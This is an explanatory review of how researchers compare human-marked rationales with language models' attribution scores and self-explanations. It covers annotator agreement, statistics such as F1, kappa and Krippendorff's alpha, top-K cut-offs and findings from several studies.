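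Rationales for different labels are hard to compare. Jakobsen and colleagues collected labels and rationales from six groups of people and compared the rationales only where all six had chosen the same label. That left 152 of 263 sentences from film reviews, 209 of 480 from a second sentiment dataset, DynaSent, and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. These were probably the clearer cases, so agreement on the full sets might well have been lower.

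*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses both approaches. In SST, which contains the 263 film-review sentences, about eight crowdworkers chose a label for each sentence before marking it. The researchers discarded rationales from people who chose the wrong label, averaged the rest and applied a cut-off of one half. The second set, mSST, has 250 film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian. In each language, two native speakers with linguistic training were given the correct label and marked the sentences. Any of these differences could explain why a model agrees better with one set than the other, so comparing SST with mSST can't isolate the effect of supplying the label.

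Nobody marked words as evidence for one version of the SST rationales. The original dataset contains sentiment ratings for every phrase in a sentence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) converted these ratings into rationales with an algorithm that included a phrase if its sentiment was stronger than that of any of its parts. The resulting rationales covered 34.6% of the words on average, compared with 29.6% in the crowdworkers' markings.

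The wording of the instruction can also affect which words annotators mark. For the sentiment datasets, Jakobsen and colleagues asked annotators to mark all the words that showed evidence for their chosen label. For the common-sense questions, they asked them to mark a word if "removing it will decrease your confidence toward your chosen label". To follow the second instruction, annotators have to imagine a leave-one-out test on themselves. In a review that calls a film "superb and brilliant", an annotator looking for evidence would mark both adjectives, but one imagining each removal in turn might mark neither, because the other adjective would still be there.

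The researchers chose the removal wording to encourage short, precise rationales. Annotators still marked 33.0% of the words in the common-sense questions, slightly more than in either sentiment dataset. Jakobsen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions. Since the task and the wording changed together, the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the task.

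### How closely people agree

Brandl and Eberle also used RaFoLa, a dataset of 989 news articles that annotators had checked for 11 signs of forced labour. Two annotators marked the same 100 articles, and their rationales had an intersection-over-union of 0.73, which is the number of words that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked. Only one person annotated each of the other 889 articles, so agreement on those is unknown.

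Annotators agreed much less on Climate-Fever, a dataset of claims about climate change paired with passages retrieved automatically from Wikipedia. Brandl and Eberle selected 104 claims and 520 passages, and three annotators marked the words that supported or refuted each claim. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36. One claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no mention of where or when. Some of its passages give specific periods, and one mentions bears without specifying polar bears. Annotators had to decide whether such a passage was relevant before marking any words in it.

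The figures of 0.73 and 0.36 are not comparable, so RaFoLa's annotators did not necessarily agree twice as well. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts words that neither person marked, while intersection-over-union does neither. The Climate-Fever annotators also had to agree on whether a word supported or refuted the claim.

Agreement between people is a useful reference point for judging agreement between models and people. If a model and a person reach a kappa of 0.35 on texts where two people reach only 0.36, the model agrees with a person about as well as another person does. On the programming descriptions, where the labellers reached about 0.7, a kappa of 0.35 would be well below human agreement. The comparison works only if both figures use the same statistic, texts and rules for selecting words.

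A model's score can exceed the agreement between human annotators, because researchers often combine several people's choices before comparing them with the model's. Suppose three annotators each mark the same two words, plus one word that nobody else marks. Any two of them have an intersection-over-union of 0.5, since they share two of the four words marked between them. A majority vote keeps only the two shared words, so a model that selects exactly those words scores 1. The model scores higher because the vote removed the words that only one annotator marked. A fairer comparison would score each annotator against the combined choices of the others, and score the model against those same combined choices.

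### Annotators' backgrounds

Most of these datasets rely on two or three annotators, so it matters whether other people would have marked the same words. Jakobsen and colleagues divided their annotators into six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White, as the recruitment platform defined them). Each group provided one rationale per text. The analysis included 744 people, who marked about ten texts each.

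The groups' rationales differed systematically even where everyone had chosen the same label. White annotators' rationales were on average closer to those of the other groups. Young Black annotators' rationales overlapped least with the others, especially on the two sentiment datasets. Agreement was highest on DynaSent and lowest on the common-sense questions. One of these questions is where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the agreed answer is a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues note that one person might justify this answer with "people standing" and another with "a line outside".

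Only one person from each group marked each text, so the study didn't measure how much two people from the same group would differ on the same sentence. Some of the gap between groups may therefore be ordinary variation between individuals. Differences in how many words people mark could also lower the overlap, even if the groups had similar views about which words matter most. But nobody could take part in more than one dataset, so the lower overlap for young Black annotators appeared in separate samples of people and is less likely to be due to chance.

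The ethnicity categories were imprecise. Many people whom the platform listed as Latino described themselves as White in the researchers' survey. Jakobsen and colleagues excluded people whose answers didn't match, but acknowledged that the mismatches weren't necessarily errors, because many people identify with more than one ethnicity. The results may therefore not apply to people with mixed identities.

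In the same study, models' rationales on sentiment tended to match those of older annotators better, so a model's agreement score could change if the researchers recruited different people. Nobody has shown this for programming descriptions, where a correct program limits which words can reasonably count as important.

### Missing words and missing evidence

Even careful annotators leave out relevant words, sometimes because they weren't told to mark them all. Carton and colleagues found that instructions varied across six datasets. Annotators of Wikipedia comments were told to identify every personal attack, while annotators of one set of long film reviews were not told to mark all the evidence. The film-review annotators marked only 11.3% of the words.

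Rationales can be incomplete even when annotators are told to mark everything. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the rationale included only one. When the researchers removed the marked words, a model's confidence that the comment was an attack fell by only 0.001, because the other insult was still there. Another rationale, for the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, included the release date from the supporting passage but omitted the album's title. A reader couldn't tell from the marked words what had come out that year.

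Carton and colleagues tested completeness more broadly by removing human rationales from texts and running RoBERTa, an older language model they had trained on each task, on what remained. Its average confidence in its original answer fell by 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fall would generally have been larger if the rationales had contained all the evidence and the model had relied only on evidence.

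The test can't separate gaps in a rationale from faults in the model. In one example, a passage says that a man "sits" on a couch and a second sentence says that he is "laying" down. The annotator marked those two words, which contradict each other. When the model was given only the marked words, it lost almost all its confidence in its original answer, apparently because it had not learned that sitting and lying down conflict. The rationale therefore scored low even though it was complete.

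Rationales can also contain more words than a model needs. When Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the rationales for film reviews and Wikipedia comments, the remaining words were often still enough for the model to reach its original answer. This redundancy makes agreement harder to interpret. If a review contains ten words of praise and the annotator marks six, a model that relies only on the other four has used good evidence but has no words in common with the human rationale. Partly for this reason, Carton and colleagues advise against simply treating human rationales as a gold standard.

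Some labels have no words for an annotator to mark. A Wikipedia comment counts as harmless because it contains no attack, and rationales for such comments covered less than 5% of the words on average, compared with 35% for comments with an attack. Jakobsen and colleagues left neutral sentences out of their sentiment datasets for a similar reason. An attribution method still scores every word of a harmless comment, and if the human rationale is empty, even the highest-scoring words will match nothing.

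## How agreement is calculated

To compare a model's important words with a person's, a researcher needs a list from each. The person supplies a list directly, but importance scores only rank the words, so the researcher usually keeps the K highest-scoring words (the top K).

Suppose a person marks "breath", "problem" and "step-by-step" in the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", and an attribution method gives the words these invented scores:

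| Word | Marked by the person | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Take | no | 0.10 |
| a | no | 0.01 |
| deep | no | 0.09 |
| breath | yes | 0.06 |
| and | no | 0.02 |
| work | no | 0.25 |
| on | no | 0.03 |
| this | no | 0.02 |
| problem | yes | 0.20 |
| step-by-step | yes | 0.15 |

The model's top 3 is "work", "problem" and "step-by-step". Its top 5 also includes "take" and "deep".

### Overlap between the lists

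Precision is the share of the model's selected words that the person also marked. Recall is the share of the person's words that the model selected. The top 3 contains two of the person's three words, so precision and recall are both 2/3. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two lists, here 4/6, or 0.67.

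The Jaccard index is another name for intersection-over-union. The top 3 and the person's list share two of the four words that appear on either list, so the index is 0.50. For any pair of lists, the Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it is lower than F1 unless the lists are identical or share no words. A Jaccard index of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 represent the same amount of overlap.

With the top 5 words, recall stays at 2/3, because neither "take" nor "deep" is on the person's list. Precision falls to 2/5, F1 to 0.50 and the Jaccard index to 0.33.

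DeYoung and colleagues also use intersection-over-union to decide whether two phrases match. If a person marks "a deep breath" and the model selects "deep breath", the phrases share two of three words. This overlap of 2/3 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the whole phrase counts as found. If the model selects only "breath", the overlap is 1/3 and the phrase counts as missed. The F1 score for matched phrases would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the F1 score for individual words would be 0.80 and 0.50.

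### Correcting for chance

Two lists can overlap by luck, especially if they are long compared with the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of words that are in both selections or in neither, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The person's selection and the model's top 3 agree on eight of the ten words, with two in both and six in neither, so pₒ is 0.80. Each selection contains 30% of the words. Two random selections of that size would both include a given word 9% of the time and both omit it 49% of the time, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

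With the top 5, pₒ is 0.60 and pₑ is 0.50, so kappa is only 0.20. Kappa falls more steeply than F1 because a longer list is more likely to include the person's words by luck. Brandl and Eberle chose kappa over F1 partly for this reason. They also note that F1 has a higher baseline when people or models select close to half of the words. A model that selected all ten words in the example would have a kappa of 0, because it had not distinguished any word from any other, but its F1 would still be 0.46.

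Kappa also depends on the length of the prompt. If the prompt had 100 words and the two three-word lists stayed the same, kappa would be 0.66 instead of 0.52, because the lists would be much less likely to share two words by chance. F1 and the Jaccard index would not change.

Short prompts make kappa erratic. If the model and the human each pick three words from a ten-word prompt, kappa can only be −0.43, 0.05, 0.52 or 1, depending on whether they share none, one, two or three words. A model choosing its three words at random would reach 0.52 or more 18% of the time, so a result from a single prompt means little. Brandl and Eberle calculate kappa for each text and then average across texts, which reduces this noise but gives a short text as much influence as a long one.

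Texts in which the person marks no words need separate treatment. Recall is undefined because its denominator is zero, and kappa is 0 whether the model selects one word or many.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of words on which the two sides differ, 0.20 for the top 3. To get Dₑ, we pool all 20 choices, ten from each side, and calculate how often two choices drawn at random would differ. Six of the 20 are selections and 14 are not, so Dₑ is (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19), or 0.44, and alpha is 0.55. For the top 5, alpha is 0.21. Kou and colleagues preferred alpha to kappa because it handles missing data and different numbers of annotators better.

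Alpha is close to kappa when the two lists have similar lengths, but much lower when they don't. Kappa calculates chance agreement from the length of each list, so it already accounts for a model's tendency to select many words. Alpha calculates chance agreement from the two lists combined, so a difference in length counts as disagreement. A model that selected all ten words would have a kappa of 0 and an alpha of −0.46.

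*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) introduced a measure called agreement@k. It gives each word a value equal to the share of lists that include it, then averages over the words on at least one list. In the top 3 example, "problem" and "step-by-step" get 1, while "breath" and "work" get 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Two lists with no words in common would score 0.5, so a respectable-looking score may reflect very little overlap.

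| Statistic | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Agreement@k | 0.75 | 0.67 |

If one study reports agreement of 0.75 and another reports 0.50, they may have found exactly the same overlap.

### Using the whole ranking

The area under the precision-recall curve does not require choosing K. The researcher lowers the cut-off one word at a time, calculates precision and recall at each step, plots one against the other and measures the area under the curve. DeYoung and colleagues use this measure for models that give every token a score.

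A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each rank where a marked word appears. In the example, the marked words "problem", "step-by-step" and "breath" rank second, third and sixth. Precision at those ranks is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/6, so the area is 0.56. If "work" had ranked third instead of first, the area would be 0.83, but F1 would still be 0.67 because the top 3 would contain the same words.

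If the ten words were in random order, the area would average 0.45, so 0.56 is only a little better than chance. In a long text, the chance level is close to the share of words the person marked.

The area is less useful for self-explanations, because a model that only lists important words hasn't ranked the remaining words. People's choices also contain little information about order. Kamp and colleagues had three annotators per text, so each word could have only four values (marked by none, one, two or all three). Many words tied, and the researchers broke these ties at random.

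### From tokens to words

Importance scores are often assigned to tokens, while people mark whole words. Kou and colleagues give the example of "separate", which a model may split into "separ" and "ate". To calculate alpha, they converted the labellers' word choices into token choices. If the labellers had marked "separate", both pieces counted as marked.

Under this rule, a word counts more if the model splits it into several tokens. A model that selects "separ" but not "ate" gets half credit for "separate", and a long word can take up several places in the top K.

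When a model splits a word into several tokens, a researcher can combine the token scores into one score for the word, but the word's rank then depends on the method. Suppose "separate" is split into "separ", which scores 0.30, and "ate", which scores 0.10, while the unsplit word "list" scores 0.25. "Separate" ranks above "list" if the researcher adds its token scores (0.40) or takes the higher one (0.30), but below "list" if the researcher averages them (0.20). Adding tends to favour words with many tokens, while averaging can give a low score to a word whose importance is concentrated in one token.

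The definition of a word also affects the result. The worked example treats "step-by-step" as one word. If it counted as three, the prompt would have 12 words, and the person and the model would each have selected five, with four in common. F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 and kappa from 0.52 to 0.66, even though the text each selected would be unchanged.

### How the cut-off can reverse a conclusion

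Kou and colleagues calculated agreement at three cut-offs. These are their results for CodeGen-2.7B, a model that writes code, using the method that replaces each word with BERT's prediction:

| K | Precision | Recall | F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.8% | 43.2% | 47.1% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 41.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 36.8% | 90.7% | 52.4% | 0.13 |

The model's agreement with programmers is highest at K = 20 when measured by F1, but at K = 5 when measured by alpha. Alpha falls by more than half between K = 5 and K = 20. The model, the importance scores and the human choices are the same in every row.

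F1 is high at K = 20 mostly because of the cut-off. Another model in the study, GPT-J-6B, had an F1 of only 6.0% at K = 5 when the researchers used attention weights from its first layer. Its alpha was −0.21, so its top words matched the programmers' choices less often than random words would have. At K = 20, the same weights gave an F1 of 46.9%, not far below CodeGen's 52.4%.

Many of the task descriptions were probably too short for a top 20 to measure agreement well. CodeGen's precision and recall at K = 5 and K = 10 both imply that the programmers had marked about six words per description. If so, the figures for K = 20 imply that the model's list averaged only about 15 words, presumably because many descriptions had fewer than 20. For those descriptions, the "top 20" included every word, so F1 depended only on how many words the programmers had marked.

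The two statistics can also rank attribution methods differently by how closely they match human judgements. For CodeGen at K = 20, BERT replacement had a higher F1 than SHAP (52.4% against 47.9%) but a lower alpha (0.13 against 0.16). This is surprising because BERT replacement also had higher precision and recall. The discrepancy may arise because the two methods split the descriptions into different tokens, so 20 tokens covered a larger share of the text for one than for the other.

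*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) explains that a low K can leave out important tokens, while a high K includes unimportant ones and artificially raises agreement. No fixed K suits texts of very different lengths. Kamp and colleagues used sentence pairs of 5 to 113 tokens, with an average of 21, so a K of 4 would cover most of the shortest pair but almost none of the longest.

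One proposal is to choose K, the number of top-scoring tokens treated as important, separately for each text by counting peaks in the scores. A token is a peak if it scores higher than both its neighbours and the average for the text. The number of peaks depended on the attribution method, ranging from 4.5 per text for a version of SHAP to 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank to the real text. Annotators had marked four tokens on average. Agreement with people was about as good as when K was fixed at four, so the method could be useful when nobody knows how many words people would mark.

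Looking for peaks works less well when important words are next to each other. In the worked example, only "work" and "problem" are peaks. "Step-by-step" has the third-highest score, but the method leaves it out because it comes straight after "problem", which scores higher. F1 falls to 0.40. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated key tokens may not reflect people's tendency to group words into phrases.

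Researchers must also choose how to rank words with negative scores. In the review "The plot drags, but Adams is superb", "drags" may lower a model's confidence in the label "positive" and therefore get a large negative score. If words are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, "drags" may enter the top K, but if they are ranked from most positive to most negative, it will come near the bottom. Someone marking evidence for "positive" would leave "drags" out, so the second ranking would agree better with that person's choices, even though the word strongly affects the model.

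### Matching the number of words people chose

A model can disagree with people about which words are important and about how many are. To separate the two, Fayyaz and colleagues asked models for self-explanations under three rules. The model either chose how many words to select, selected a fixed share of the text, or selected exactly as many words as the human annotators had marked in that text. The fixed share was 20% for e-SNLI, the dataset with the sentences about children playing, and 13% for MedicalBios.

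These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for GPT-4 Turbo with the longer of the study's two prompts. The last column gives the score for random words in the same number as people marked:

| Dataset | Own number | Fixed share | Same number as people | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 47.24 | 45.27 | 55.33 | 27 |
| MedicalBios | 51.89 | 47.81 | 59.28 | 22 |

Matching the human count raised GPT-4 Turbo's F1 by about eight points on e-SNLI and seven on MedicalBios, so part of its apparent disagreement with people had come from the length of its lists. The fixed share lowered F1 on both datasets, so limiting length helped only when the limit fitted the individual text. Matching the human count made little difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo on e-SNLI, where it scored 43.96 with its own number of words and 43.85 with the human number.

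The matched scores may slightly overstate agreement, because the number of words people marked is a clue to which words they chose. If a model is told that people marked two words in a pair of contradictory sentences, it may look for one conflicting word in each, such as "Five" and "ten". A larger number is a sign that people marked phrases.

When the two lists have the same length, precision, recall and F1 are equal, and the expected F1 from random selection is the share of words that the person marked, which is 0.30 in the worked example. F1 scores from texts with different shares of marked words should therefore be compared with their chance levels as well as with each other. GPT-4 Turbo's matched scores on e-SNLI and MedicalBios differ by only four points, but they are 28 and 37 points above random selection, respectively.

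Human annotators don't agree perfectly with each other either. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority vote of three and found an average F1 of 80 out of 100 and a kappa of 0.74. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 of 55.33 is a little over halfway between random selection and that human figure. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and each annotator's own choices counted towards the majority vote.

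### The chance level in the ZIP survey

The ZIP study reported a Jaccard index of 0.47 between its scores and people's choices. On a common agreement scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". Brandl and Eberle use this scale for kappa, which is corrected for chance. The Jaccard index isn't, and its chance level can be high when people choose from a short list.

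People could choose from three words in "Let's think step-by-step", so anyone who picked at least one had seven possible choices: three single words, three pairs and the full set. If two people each chose one of the seven at random, their average Jaccard index would be 21/49, or about 0.43.

Agreement expected by chance is lower when there are more words to choose from. If a person and a model each pick three words at random from the same six, they share all three words in 1 of 20 cases, two words in 9, one word in 9 and no words in 1. The Jaccard indices for these outcomes are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the average over the 20 cases is 0.365.

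We can rescale the survey's result in the same way as kappa, by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the largest possible improvement on it:

| Menu | Jaccard index by chance | 0.47 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Three options, any choice of one to three | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Six options, three picks | 0.365 | 0.17 |
| Ten options, three picks | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the Landis and Koch scale, 0.07 and 0.17 are "slight" agreement and 0.34 is "fair". With three picks, a menu would need about 19 options for the corrected value to reach "moderate". The boundaries are arbitrary, since Landis and Koch based them on personal opinion.

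Across seven prompts with six options each, random picks would produce an average Jaccard index of 0.47 or more about 11% of the time. Real participants don't pick at random, and the menus may have varied in length, so this doesn't show that the agreement was due to luck. But calling 0.47 "moderate agreement" isn't justified without the chance level for the menus people actually saw.

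## How agreement changes with the scoring method and the task

Kou and colleagues compared their twelve scoring methods with the same programmers' choices, so differences in agreement come from the methods, not the people. They averaged the results over five open-source models that write code: InCoder-1.3B, PolyCoder-2.7B, CodeGen-2.7B, CodeParrot-1.5B and GPT-J-6B. The averages exclude GPT-4.

These are the averages for seven of the twelve methods. "Reading" and "writing" are the stages at which the researchers added up the scores.

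| Scoring method | F1, K = 5 | Alpha, K = 5 | F1, K = 10 | Alpha, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT replacement | 45.7% | 0.27 | 51.4% | 0.26 |
| Input×Gradient, writing | 38.3% | 0.22 | 47.9% | 0.31 |
| Saliency, writing | 37.5% | 0.21 | 46.7% | 0.29 |
| Attention, all layers, writing | 33.2% | 0.12 | 46.4% | 0.25 |
| Attention, last layer, writing | 30.9% | 0.10 | 47.2% | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.11 | 41.5% | 0.18 |
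| Attention, all layers, reading | 24.4% | 0.00 | 39.8% | 0.14 |

BERT replacement clearly agrees best with programmers at K = 5. At K = 10, Kou and colleagues report a lower alpha for it than for all four gradient methods and last-layer attention, yet they write that it leads on both statistics. At K = 20, it had the highest F1 of the twelve methods but the lowest alpha. They later write, more accurately, that it leads in all but two settings.

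BERT replacement's lead on F1 may come partly from how it splits the text. For CodeGen, the words the programmers chose made up about 6.0 units per description in the comparison with BERT replacement and about 6.6 in the comparison with Input×Gradient, so ten BERT units probably covered more of the description than ten Input×Gradient units.

### How the methods behave on different models

SHAP's agreement was low probably because the researchers sampled too few altered descriptions to estimate its scores accurately. For CodeGen, its precision was 33.0% at K = 5, 32.9% at K = 10 and 33.0% at K = 20. A random ranking would produce a similarly flat pattern, because each extra word would be as likely to match as the words before it. BERT replacement's precision fell as K rose, as expected when a method ranks the best matches first. SHAP's alpha was a little above zero, so its ranking may not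 have been entirely random.

BERT replacement gave nearly the same result for all five models, with F1 between 44.3% and 47.1% at K = 5. This may be because BERT supplies the same replacements whichever code model researchers study. BERT can often predict words like "a" or "of", which therefore appear unimportant, but is less likely to predict "largest" or "sort". The method may therefore favour the kinds of words programmers mark, and some of its agreement with people may have little to do with the code model.

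Agreement between attention scores and human judgements varied far more from model to model. With first-layer weights from the reading stage, F1 at K = 5 was 41.5% for InCoder but only 9.0% for CodeGen, and lower still for GPT-J. The three models other than CodeGen and GPT-J averaged 36.1%, not far below the gradient methods. CodeGen and GPT-J were well below chance, presumably because their first layers attended most to tokens that people rarely mark, such as punctuation. Kou and colleagues suggest that attention scores agree poorly with people because they leave out other parts of the network that affect the output, but missing information would normally push agreement towards chance rather than below it.

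Attention also produced the highest agreement in the study. CodeParrot's last-layer weights, again from the reading stage, reached an F1 of 60.8% and an alpha of 0.48 at K = 10. Yet CodeParrot was the weakest of the models at programming, solving 3.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. CodeGen solved 23.7% but had an F1 of only 47.4% by the same method. A model can evidently give high scores to the words programmers consider essential and still fail to write a correct program.

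Kou and colleagues advise researchers to use scores from the writing stage, which agreed better with people on average. For Input×Gradient the improvement was tiny, from 37.9% to 38.3% at K = 5, and it didn't hold for every model. PolyCoder's F1 was lower at the writing stage (33.6%) than at the reading stage (38.0%).

### Which highlights programmers preferred

In the same study, 22 computer science students with an average of 5.6 years of programming experience rated three of the methods. For each of eight tasks, the students read the description and CodeGen's code for it. They then saw copies of the description with each method's top 10 tokens highlighted. The researchers hid the methods' names and varied their order.

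Students rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the highlighted words matched the ones they had focused on when reading the description. SHAP averaged 5.13, Input×Gradient 4.59 and attention 3.62. SHAP also scored highest when students rated how well the highlights explained the model's success or failure, and whether they would want to see such highlights in real work.

This is surprising because SHAP overlapped less than Input×Gradient with the words that the labellers had marked. For CodeGen at K = 10, F1 was 41.1% for SHAP and 49.2% for Input×Gradient. The attention result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the method as last-layer attention in the study design (F1 of 45.2%) but as attention over all layers in the results (39.3%). If the students saw last-layer attention, then SHAP, which they rated highest, had the least overlap of the methods they saw.

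The small number of tasks could be enough to explain the difference. The F1 scores are averages over 1,138 descriptions, and SHAP may have done better than usual on the eight the students saw. Calculating F1 for those eight alone would test this.

The students were also different people from the labellers, and they judged words that a method had already chosen, whereas the labellers chose words themselves from an unmarked description, using agreed categories. Accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than coming up with it independently. The students had also just read CodeGen's program, so they may have preferred words that corresponded to something in the code, even when a correct program would have depended on other words.

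F1 also counts every wrong word equally. A highlighted comma or half a word looks like an obvious mistake, while an unnecessary noun may look sensible. If Input×Gradient found more of the marked words but its mistakes were more obvious, readers could reasonably have preferred SHAP. Nobody has tested this explanation on the eight tasks.

SHAP's advantage over Input×Gradient was modest, with p-values of 0.02 for how well the highlights explained the result and 0.05 for wanting to see them. These values are approximate because the test assumes independent ratings, but the same students rated every method. SHAP's advantage over attention was much larger, with p-values below 0.0001. The students did not see BERT replacement, so the paper's conclusion that programmers prefer perturbation methods is based only on SHAP.

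Even with the highlights, 14 of the 22 students said they lacked trust in the model. Some wanted to know which part of the description had led to which part of the code. A single list of ten words can't show this, because it combines each word's importance over the whole program.

### Self-explanations compared with attribution scores

In text classification, researchers can also compare attribution scores with the words a model lists when asked which ones mattered. Fayyaz and colleagues did this for three open-source models on e-SNLI (sentence pairs) and MedicalBios (short biographies). The table gives each method's F1 score, in per cent, when it selected as many words as people had marked.

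| Method | e-SNLI: Mistral-7B | e-SNLI: Llama-2-7B | e-SNLI: Llama-3-8B | MedicalBios: Mistral-7B | MedicalBios: Llama-2-7B | MedicalBios: Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.03 | 48.69 | 30.56 | 41.01 | 35.08 | 24.30 |
| Saliency | 46.07 | 37.25 | 39.78 | 38.30 | 41.49 | 36.36 |
| Input×Gradient | 38.86 | 36.66 | 44.76 | 37.08 | 40.45 | 39.48 |
| Self-explanation, long prompt | 45.93 | 50.93 | 41.67 | 48.43 | 52.23 | 58.85 |
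| Self-explanation, short prompt | 46.97 | 47.34 | 44.65 | 48.08 | 50.54 | 58.17 |
| Random words | 27 | 27 | 27 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

A self-explanation had the highest F1 in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI, where Input×Gradient led by 0.11 points. On e-SNLI, the best self-explanation beat the best attribution method by 0.9 points for Mistral and 2.2 for Llama 2. The gaps were much larger on MedicalBios, at 7.4 points for Mistral, 10.7 for Llama 2 and 19.4 for Llama 3. The MedicalBios figures are less precise because the dataset has only 100 biographies, but the advantage appears in all three models.

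Llama 3's Input×Gradient scores beat random selection by similar margins on both datasets, 18 points on e-SNLI and 17 on MedicalBios. The model's self-explanations were at most 18 points above random on e-SNLI but 37 points above on MedicalBios. Listing words associated with "surgeon" may be easier than finding the exact words that make two sentences conflict, because the model can recognise "surgical" and "MRCS" one at a time but has to compare "Five" with "ten".

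The experiment's design also somewhat favoured self-explanations. The prompt included the correct label and asked for the words that supported it, much like the human annotators' task. A model could therefore list sensible words even if it would have chosen the wrong label itself. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that attribution scores do worse partly because they depend on how well the model classifies. Before any extra training, the three models' accuracy on e-SNLI was close to random, and some gave the same label to every pair.

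None of the three attribution methods was consistently the best. On e-SNLI, saliency came first for Mistral, attention for Llama 2 and Input×Gradient for Llama 3. On MedicalBios, however, attention was Llama 2's worst method, and for Llama 3 it was only slightly better than randomly chosen words on either dataset. The choice of method can also change which model agrees more with people. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 scores far higher than Llama 3 with attention (48.69 against 30.56) but lower with Input×Gradient (36.66 against 44.76).

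The number of words selected mattered as much as many of these differences. When Fayyaz and colleagues selected a fixed share of each text, every attribution method's F1 was 7 to 13 points lower than when they selected as many words as humans had. A comparison between two methods can therefore be misleading if one selects a fixed share and the other selects as many words as humans did.

### The effect of fine-tuning

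If attribution scores agree poorly with people because the models can't do the task, training them on it should improve agreement. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the three open-source models to classify the examples in each dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They went through the training data five times, and for e-SNLI they used 5,000 sentence pairs.

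Llama 2's results on e-SNLI fit the prediction. With the number of words matched to the human count, F1 changed as follows:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 37.25 | 45.63 |
| Input×Gradient | 36.66 | 46.01 |
| Self-explanation, long prompt | 50.93 | 50.58 |
| Self-explanation, short prompt | 47.34 | 49.43 |

Input×Gradient gained more than nine points, while the self-explanations hardly changed. The gap between Input×Gradient and the long prompt shrank from about 14 points to less than 5. Even so, neither gradient method reached the 48.69 that attention weights had scored before fine-tuning.

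One example suggests what went wrong before fine-tuning. Llama 2 wrongly answered "entailment", the label for a second sentence that follows from the first. Its Input×Gradient scores were concentrated on the word "entailment" in the instruction, with little on the two sentences. After fine-tuning, the scores were spread more evenly and the answer was correct. If a model largely ignores the sentences, gradient methods are unlikely to give high scores to the words that people marked in them.

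Llama 2 seems to have been able to say which words supported a label it was given before it could reliably choose the label itself. Fine-tuning taught it to classify, which would not help its self-explanations in the same way and would explain why the gradient scores improved most.

However, task accuracy isn't the whole explanation. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that gradient scores agreed better with human judgements on a task that their models did badly. They asked two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B to classify the titles of 200 food recalls by hazard, such as allergens or bacteria, and 200 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. The models' F1 was 0.30 to 0.36 on the food titles and around 0.9 on the film reviews.

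Gradient scores nevertheless correlated with the human annotations for the food titles but not for the film reviews. The food titles averaged 95 characters and usually had one or two important words, such as the name of a bacterium. The review snippets averaged 344 characters, with evidence spread throughout. A model can give "salmonella" a lot of weight and still choose the wrong category, but it can classify a film review correctly from any of several phrases. Carton and colleagues found that annotators of long film reviews often leave some evidence unmarked, so a relevant word that nobody marked may get a high gradient score.

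On the films, self-explanations agreed with the human annotations better than gradients did. But the model picked exactly the passage people had marked in some snippets and a passage with no overlap in others. On the food titles, self-explanations correlated clearly with the annotations. In both tasks, Randl and colleagues asked the model for as many phrases as people had marked, which helps self-explanations for the same reasons as in Fayyaz's experiment.

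*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, covered larger models and a third task. It studied models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and again found that self-explanations largely correlated with human judgement.

### Short reviews, long articles and climate claims

For newer models, agreement also varies widely with the type of text. In the May 2026 revision of their study, Brandl and Eberle compared human rationales with self-explanations from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral. Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on short English film reviews. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on the long news articles about forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the climate claims.

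The low figures for climate claims are partly due to disagreement between people, whose average kappa with one another was only 0.36. A model with a kappa of 0.24 reaches two-thirds of that level.

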